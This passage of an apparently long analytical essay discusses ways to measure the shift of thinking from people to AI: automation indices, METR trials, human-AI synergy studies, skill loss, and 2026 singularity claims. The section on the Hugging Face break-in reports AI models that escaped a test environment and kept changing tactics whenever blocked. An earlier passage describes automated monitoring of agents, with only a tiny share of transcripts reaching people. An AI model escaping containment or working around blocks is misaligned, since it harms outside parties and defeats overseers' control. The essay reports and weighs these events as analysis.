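The R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring how thinking is divided between people and machines. Anthropic introduced it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

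According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, problems with the index include the use of AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

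A fairly gradual change could produce the jump from under 1 to 26 percent. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, with a standard deviation of half a level. With an average of 2.8, about 0.8 percent of tasks are at level 4 or above. With an average of 3.68, 26 percent are at level 4 or above and 91 percent at level 3 or above, close to Anthropic's published figures. In this example, raising the average by less than one level increases the share of tasks at level 4 or above about thirtyfold.

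Different raters can also give very different answers. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 study in which 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks. Six months later, with better models, the index put the share of work that AI led at under 1 percent. The engineers were probably thinking of small, tedious tasks, while the index covers research and development as a whole. Even so, "fully delegate" sounds like a stricter standard than "lead", yet the engineers' figure is many times larger.

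Surveys of staff also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Checking is another part of thinking that machines can take over. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor reviewed every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and passed about 50 of them to people. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which this system sent people at most about one in a million. Employees also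 see some of what their own agents do, but machines now do nearly all the routine monitoring. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure this change.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data and staff interviews to examine whether all this activity speeds up research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the evaluators. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mostly to AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

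If 80 percent of a doubling is due to AI, AI alone makes research roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, far less than the fivefold rise in commits. This is the most relevant figure for recursive self-improvement because it concerns the results of research rather than the effort put into it. It is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Time horizons

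All these measures describe how a particular company divides its work. METR's time horizon instead measures what an AI system can do on set tasks. It is the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program for testing stock trades by writing special code for graphics chips, took people about eight hours.

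METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can do by how long they would take a skilled person. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks of around three hours, which is roughly 5,400 times as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. Anthropic describes this as how long the model "could work", but the model might finish in one hour what would take a person 16. Longer tasks aren't necessarily harder, since someone can spend three hours copying addresses.

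A time horizon leaves out most of the division of work between people and machines. METR chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and checks the results. A system's horizon could grow from a day to a month while people still did all three in ordinary work.

A 50 percent success rate can also save little time. If a company gives a system ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours, and it completes five, someone has to check all ten and redo the five failures. If each check takes two hours, people spend 20 hours checking and 80 redoing, for a total of 100 hours instead of 160. If each check takes eight hours, the total is 160 hours, which saves nothing. The system has the same 16-hour horizon in both cases, but the benefit depends on how easily people can recognize a bad answer.

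Measuring how long people take to correct a machine's work would capture some of what the horizon misses. A translator might spend two seconds a word correcting a machine's drafts and one second a word correcting a colleague's. If correcting the machine's drafts also came to take one second a word, they would be as easy to correct as a person's. This measures the remaining human work directly, and a translation agency could record it without a special test.

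But translators also get faster when they trust the machine too much and stop looking for mistakes, and fluent errors are easy to miss. Easier texts take less correction, and better editing software saves time even if the drafts are no better. Editing time also has a minimum, because someone who checks a draft still has to read it. If that minimum is half a second, even the best possible machine would not bring the time below it. And a machine that translates as well as people do could still be far from doing the work of a doctor or an engineer.

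### One team, four answers

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of unit. A small team writes scheduling software for a hospital. In one month, the team and its AI agents leave the following records:

| Unit | Total | Done by machines | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as searches, edits and test runs | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% |
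| Hours that skilled people would have needed | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Choices of what to do | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Suppose the distributed-cognition definition requires machines to do more than half of the thinking. The team has passed that threshold by the first three measures and is far below it by the last, although the team is the same in every row.

Whether the combined share is above half depends on how the four shares are averaged. Their ordinary average is 63.5 percent, but their geometric average, the fourth root of their product, is about 40 percent because it gives much more weight to a very low value. A weighted average falls below half once choices get more than 42 percent of the weight and the other three measures split the rest equally. Someone who thinks that deciding what to do is the most important part of thinking could easily give it that much.

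The hours in the table don't translate directly into speed either, because they leave out the time people spend instructing and checking the agents. People still do 400 of the 1,000 hours of work themselves. If instructing and checking takes another 100 hours, the month's work takes 500 human hours, and the team is twice as fast as it would be without machines rather than two and a half times as fast.

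Choices seem to be the best unit for this definition because they show who directs the work, but they are the hardest to count. Deciding to build scheduling software is one choice, and so is deciding what to call a button. It can also be unclear who made a choice. Suppose people are credited with 190 of 200 choices, but in 150 of those a machine made a suggestion and someone clicked "approve". If those approvals were a formality, the machines made 160 of the 200 choices, and their share is 80 percent instead of 5.

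According to gentic.news, which summarizes Anthropic's findings, the best model's suggestion for the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This means that people would often do well to accept the model's suggestion, so a high approval rate can't by itself show that they have stopped thinking. The findings also don't show that researchers now leave the choice to the model.

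An observer could find out whether people or the machine make a team's decisions by following a sample of decisions through the team, as Hutchins followed bearings across a ship's bridge, and noting who raised each option and who checked the reasons for it. With the team's consent, the observer could also add twenty deliberately bad suggestions to the machine's output. If people reject eighteen of them, their approvals are real choices, but if they approve eighteen, the machine is making the decisions, even though the records credit people.

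## Controlled experiments on people with and without tools

Planting bad suggestions in a machine's output is a small experiment, because the observer changes the work. In larger experiments, researchers give the tool to some people at random, withhold it from others and compare the results. The groups should then differ only in whether they have the tool. The Anthropic engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt coding agents, so those who did may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

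### Helping a person and beating the machine

A complete comparison measures a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. The pair shows human augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy if it does better than either alone. Synergy is harder to achieve when the machine is already good.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from a team that used the same design for several tasks. People saw a case and the AI's answer, then decided for themselves.

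| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews than with the birds, but on the reviews the AI alone would have done better than the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, and that the pair is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. The person and the AI would then disagree about 48 percent of the reviews, and the pair would have chosen the right answer in about 60 percent of those disagreements. Always siding with the AI would have been right in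 69 percent. With the birds, the pair would have chosen correctly in about 86 percent of disagreements, compared with 61 percent for people who always trusted themselves.

### What hundreds of comparisons add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people without it.

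Synergy was negative, at −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), meaning that on average the person and the tool together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, which includes zero.

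The pair's relative performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Because machines keep improving, a task can go from one the person does better to one the AI does better without any change in how people work.

These averages mostly describe one arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, rather than partnership in general. Over 95 percent of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that neither could do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

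The researchers' choice of baseline also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true score of 70 percent, and each measurement is typically off by 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 71.7, so a pair that scores 70 appears to lose 1.7 points. This bias matters only when the two are close, so it can't explain the large losses where the AI is far ahead.

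Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that label images, but an early trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) used a language model. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference works, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent when the researchers wrote its instructions. Written cases leave out examining the patient, but on this test the doctors with GPT-4 mostly didn't use the better answers available to them.

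In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a review of generative AI as a whole that updates itself as new experiments appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten measured the AI alone. Its interval overlaps the earlier one, so the two reviews don't show that partnerships are getting worse, but they do show that much more capable AI has not produced synergy by itself.

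Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI did different parts of the task. Licklider would have predicted this, but the finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

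### From centaurs to engines

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers handled the tactics for both players, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005, a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to people and computers in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and that the amateurs won because they had a better process for working with their machines. This synergy is the best single case for Engelbart's view that method matters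 as much as the tool, although it comes from only one tournament.

Chess players call a team of a human and a chess program a centaur. In a 2014 *Wired* article, Kevin Kelly reported that centaurs had won 53 games in a freestyle event that year and programs 42, and took this as evidence that centaurs were still the best players. But if all 95 games were between centaurs and programs, and the two sides were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in ten. By 2014, the human contribution was already small enough to be hard to detect.

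Programs have improved greatly since then. The best are now rated roughly 700 points above the world champion and would be expected to score about 98 percent against him, though people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. A person can improve on such a program only by knowing when to overrule it. Few trials have pitted a top program against the same program with a human partner, so the common view that people no longer add anything rests mainly on the rating gap.

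Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, gives some further evidence. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Skilled users may still find better moves than careless ones, but the results can no longer show it, because two perfect players would draw.

Human skill in chess also changed before it declined. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that skill at working with chess programs was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess. People had gone from choosing moves to choosing and directing programs.

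The history of chess is awkward for anyone who defines the singularity as a partnership that outperforms both partners. By that definition, chess would have entered its singularity around 1998 and left it some years after 2005 because machines improved. The broader distributed-cognition definition avoids this problem, since it also counts a shift that leaves the person with nothing to do. But then augmentation and synergy can only describe stages on the way to the singularity, not define it.

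Other work will follow the same course as chess to the extent that it resembles chess. In medicine or research, people still have to decide what counts as success and gather information that nobody has written down. They may still have to do this even if a machine is better at every well-defined part of the work.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial on real work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Listing the tasks first was important because AI can inflate the number of lines of code written, but it could not change tasks the programmers had already defined.

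The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine-learning experts who read the study design in advance predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 percent.

The 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the gap between what the programmers felt and what happened is large at either end. The programmers reported their own working times, which is a weakness, though they also recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI was useless elsewhere. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, which left an assistant little room to help. They also used tools from early 2025.

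*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which the team began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time the original group took by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new group, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

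METR considers even these estimates unreliable because too many people refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so people gave up less money by refusing.

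In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, or by 45 percent. If the programmer keeps the second five out of the trial, the researchers measure a fall from 50 hours to 45, or only 10 percent. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he too had held back important or daunting tasks for the same reason.

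METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't choose an easier task, but the result compares two models on a single task and does not show how fast people work without either.

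Surveys are much easier to run than trials, and they give larger estimates of AI's benefits. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

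The contrast is greater at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, and one person's gain need not speed up a whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers. Given the results of the 2025 trial, a claim that AI has transformed someone's thinking needs more support than that person's own impression.

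### Taking the tool away

Comparing people with and without a tool shows what the tool adds while they use it. Researchers test whether it has also changed the people by letting them use it for a while and then removing it. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside the head to save mental work, and they studied it with computers long before chatbots.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements later remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", apparently because the words had caught their attention. The researchers took this to mean that people think of computers when they don't know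 something.

The colour-naming result failed to replicate when Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find that people forget what a computer has saved, but only when practice had shown them that the saving worked. People seem to rely on a tool to remember for them when they have reason to trust it, which is a narrower claim than that the Internet weakens memory.

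Offloading can also free people to learn something else. Storm and Stone (2015) asked people to study one file of words and then another. People remembered the second file better if they had saved the first. Offloading may therefore help people remember other things even if they remember less of what they offloaded, and a test of only the offloaded material would not measure that gain.

Evidence of harm is stronger among students. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Some had only their books and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor, a version of the chatbot that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI,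 students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use AI finished only slightly sooner and scored 50 percent on a later quiz, against 67 percent for the others. But Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more, and in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The harm seems to come from letting AI do the steps students need to practise, and a different design can avoid it.

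Professionals can lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so this is weaker evidence than the student trials. But it is close to the test suggested by Engelbart's brick, and one would not expect doctors to get worse at working without the AI if it had merely been a convenience.

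### Dependence as an indicator

These experiments suggest how to measure dependence. Let N be the score of people who never had the tool, T the score of users with it, and W the score of the same users without it. The drop when the tool disappears is

T − W = (T − N) + (N − W)

where T − N is the benefit of having the tool and N − W is the skill its users have lost or never learned. If N is 100, T is 148 and W is 83, the drop is 65 points, of which 48 are benefit and 17 are missing skill. The numbers echo the Turkish trial, although its practice problems and its exam were different tests, so they only illustrate the method.

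A large drop can therefore come from losing the tool's help, from missing skill, or from both. A carpenter without a power saw works slowly but may be as good with a handsaw as any carpenter before power tools, in which case N − W is zero. The distributed-cognition definition should count both causes, because thinking has moved in either case, but only missing skill makes the change hard to reverse. People may also lack skill in only one part of the work. For example, those who no longer recall facts may still be able to judge an answer.

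This indicator gets harder to use as dependence grows, because eventually everyone has used the tool and users refuse to give it up. But refusals like those that spoiled METR's second trial can themselves be measured. If researchers made the same offer each year, at the same pay, a rising share of refusals would show that people were becoming more attached to AI. It would not show that they had become unable to work without it, since people may refuse to do things they can still do.

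Researchers can also measure people's attachment to AI tools by asking what they would give up to keep them. In METR's survey, the median worker would have given up 29 percent of salary to keep AI tools for a month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that researchers would trade a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. The agents completed only an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Much of their value must therefore depend on people who direct them and fix their failures.

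No one had to pay these prices. Some exceeded the worker's full salary, as estimated by Claude for METR, which suggests that people found the question hard to take literally. METR proposes a better version, in which respondents stand a real chance of losing access to AI for a month. Researchers could then compare the price people named with how much worse their work became.

### Debate inside a single model

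In chess, the partnership ended with the machine alone, but some authors think that even a machine alone is a kind of group. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* by studying what reasoning models write before they answer. Evans and colleagues base their claim that intelligence is social on this experiment.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and to ordinary models. Another AI model then checked the resulting texts for four signs of conversation: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives, and a reconciliation. The share of texts containing a question followed by an answer was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The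 share containing a change of perspective was 21 points higher. These comparisons control for text length, so the differences are not just due to reasoning models writing more.

The AI judge's assessments matched a human rater's fairly well. Kim and colleagues also tested whether it could tell speakers apart by giving it transcripts of real debates with the names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, and 69 percent when there were four. This shows that the judge can distinguish real people, but not that the "voices" in a model's reasoning are separate in the same sense.

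Good reasoning may contain conversation without being caused by it, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They found a pattern in its internal activity that usually appears with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

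Strengthening the surprise pattern raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. The model's reasoning contained more questions and changes of perspective, and almost six more checks of results against the target per problem. Trying many combinations and checking each works well in Countdown, so the pattern may have helped mainly by making the model retry. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies accounted for slightly more than a fifth of the effect, but this assumes that their statistical model represents the causes correctly.

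Weakening the pattern made all four signs of conversation rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent. If the model had needed an internal debate to solve these problems, suppressing the debate should have lowered accuracy much more. Other patterns associated with conversation also helped less. Strengthening one of them at random raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern with no link to conversation.

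In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Questions and conflicts became more common anyway. Before this training, they also gave some models examples of dialogue and others examples of monologue, using the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue models solved about 38 percent and the monologue models 28 percent. A model given no examples eventually caught up with the dialogue models, though it developed conversational habits of its own along the way. In a different model, the gap grew to 40 percent against 18 percent.

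This is good evidence that reasoning as a dialogue can help small models learn, at least on the few tasks tried, but much weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems, but the direct intervention covered only one arithmetic game in one small model. Kim and colleagues are more careful and decline to say whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

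The difference matters for the claim that intelligence is social because members of a social unit should be able to work separately and have different information, and the voices in one model's reasoning share the same parameters and the same problem. A model may use the form of an argument because people wrote most of the text it learned from, and their arguments gave it examples of someone noticing a mistake.

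A stronger test would compare three arrangements using the same amount of computation: one model told to check its work without dialogue, one model that debates with itself, and several copies that each hold different evidence. If self-debate did no better than checking, then checking would explain the benefit and the dialogue would be a matter of style. If only the copies with different evidence did better, the result would support the view that groups think better than individuals, but because their members know different things, which a single model can't gain by debating itself.

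## Expert judgement and the claims that it has begun

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging only their own work. In 2026, several heads of AI companies made the much broader judgement that the singularity had begun or was close.

In January, Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer of the Grok models, posted on X that the world had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. On May 20, Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. On July 22, Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity."

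Three days later, a podcast released an interview in which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. He recalled he and his colleagues used to discuss the idea over lunch without taking it very seriously. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

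### What would make the claims true

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of these speakers has defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he adds that he seems to be the only person who asked. Without a definition or a test from the speakers, we can only ask what conditions would make each claim true.

If the singularity is defined by computing power, anyone claiming that it has begun would have to say how much computing power it requires. A single data centre passed the usual estimates for one human brain years ago, but $1,000 still doesn't buy as much computing power as Kurzweil originally estimated for the brain. Whether Musk and Altman are right depends on the level chosen, and their reported remarks don't give one.

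Under the distributed-cognition definition, anyone who claims the singularity has begun would have to say which parts of thinking have moved from people to machines. By Anthropic's own count, AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, which is a large change in one kind of work. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

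Musk came closest to giving a reason when he wrote, in a post that Axios quotes, that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Good's definition requires more than that, because a system could be superhuman at many things without being able to design a better system. Pocket calculators, for example, have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades but cannot design better calculators. Hassabis claimed less, because placing us in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead, but he did not say how we would know when it had begun.

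### Altman's earlier essay

A year earlier, Altman (2025) had made a more careful claim in *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing returns from beyond a black hole's event horizon, and the singularity lies further in. Taken literally, Altman claimed in 2025 only that there was no way back, whereas in 2026 he claimed that the world had reached the singularity.

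But the essay also describes AI's contribution to AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Shivam points out that Altman distinguished this from an AI system rewriting its own code entirely by itself. The podcast remark, as quoted, has no such qualification. According to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian news report *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, Altman also suggested in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every area by 2030. On that schedule, Good's ultraintelligent machine did not yet exist when Altman said the singularity was here.

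Altman seems to mean something more gradual. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's version, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. This makes Altman's claim hard to refute, because each new capability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, and an ordinary day is no evidence against it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He accepts that much of Altman's essay is good but thinks Altman is trying to reassure readers about a change that will go badly by default. He disputes whether the singularity will be gentle, which is a separate question from whether it has started.

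### Who disputes the facts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that Altman himself believes the threshold has been met. Only a month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Shivam relays this from *Business Insider*, along with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that rapid progress is not itself the singularity.

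Yampolskiy told Popular Science that his criterion for the singularity is that machines take over science and engineering, making progress too fast for people to follow. He sees a small version of this in AI research, where experts no longer know the state of the art. However, people can also fall behind because other people publish too much, so his example shows that progress is hard to follow but not that machines have taken over the research.

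The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep what it learns from one job to the next. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison of current AI with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also argues that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. This is a real limitation, but it may not prevent Good's loop, because a system that forgets everything could still help design a successor that remembers.

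Bostrom also thinks we may not notice when the singularity begins, just as someone falling into a black hole feels nothing special at the event horizon. But a physicist who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is. Similarly, people with a good enough theory of what to measure might detect a self-sustaining acceleration even if daily life felt the same.

Marcus argues that the singularity hasn't arrived on any of the usual definitions. People have not merged with computers, the future has not become unpredictable, and companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are hiring again. As for Good's machine, Marcus had listed ten tasks for a bet on whether AI would match the best people, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. He thought current AI could do no more than two of them. That estimate may need revising, because he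 made it before OpenAI announced in September a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

He is less convincing on control. He says people can still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't, but being able to switch it off doesn't help much if nobody with the authority to do so will act. More than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies had just asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development because, as one of them put it, no company is willing to stop alone.

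### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and cited the break-in as evidence that AI had already escaped human control. The models found an unknown software flaw and took about 17,600 actions over several days, changing tactics whenever something blocked them. According to Hoque in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar cases, or about one in 47,000.

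Others saw a security failure. The models were trying to score well on a hacking test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI had not isolated the system properly (*Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*). The models could still be dangerous under these explanations, but losing control of a machine does not satisfy any of the three definitions considered here. A machine could escape without designing a better one, and machines could also take over most research while remaining contained.

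### Who disputes the word

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", though he was not doubting the technology. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports Huang's claim in March that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the general abilities of a person, already exists. Kahn adds that nobody agrees on what that term means either. Huang and Marcus both reject the word "singularity", but they disagree completely about what machines can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to call the change "the AI exponential".

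Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, object to the comparison between human and machine intelligence that underlies the term "singularity". They argue that the two cannot be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a serious problem for definitions that require a point where machines overtake people in general. It matters less for a definition based on the division of thinking between people and tools, because that division can be recorded separately for each kind of work.

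The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. Exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve, so feeling that we are at a turning point is poor evidence that we are at one.

Shivam reports that 444 days separated the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The next two gaps between leading models were 186 and 73 days, each about 40 percent as long as the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many models would have appeared in the following seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026. Companies also decide what to call a new model, so faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress.

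### A more precise claim

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a claim that researchers could test. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration caused by AI that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software improvements, which a company can use almost immediately.

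Their model supposes that AI does all AI research. If A is the quality of the software,

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where λ is the return to extra research effort and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This is the earlier growth equation with λ − β in place of a. Progress accelerates if r, which is λ/β, is greater than 1. The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9.

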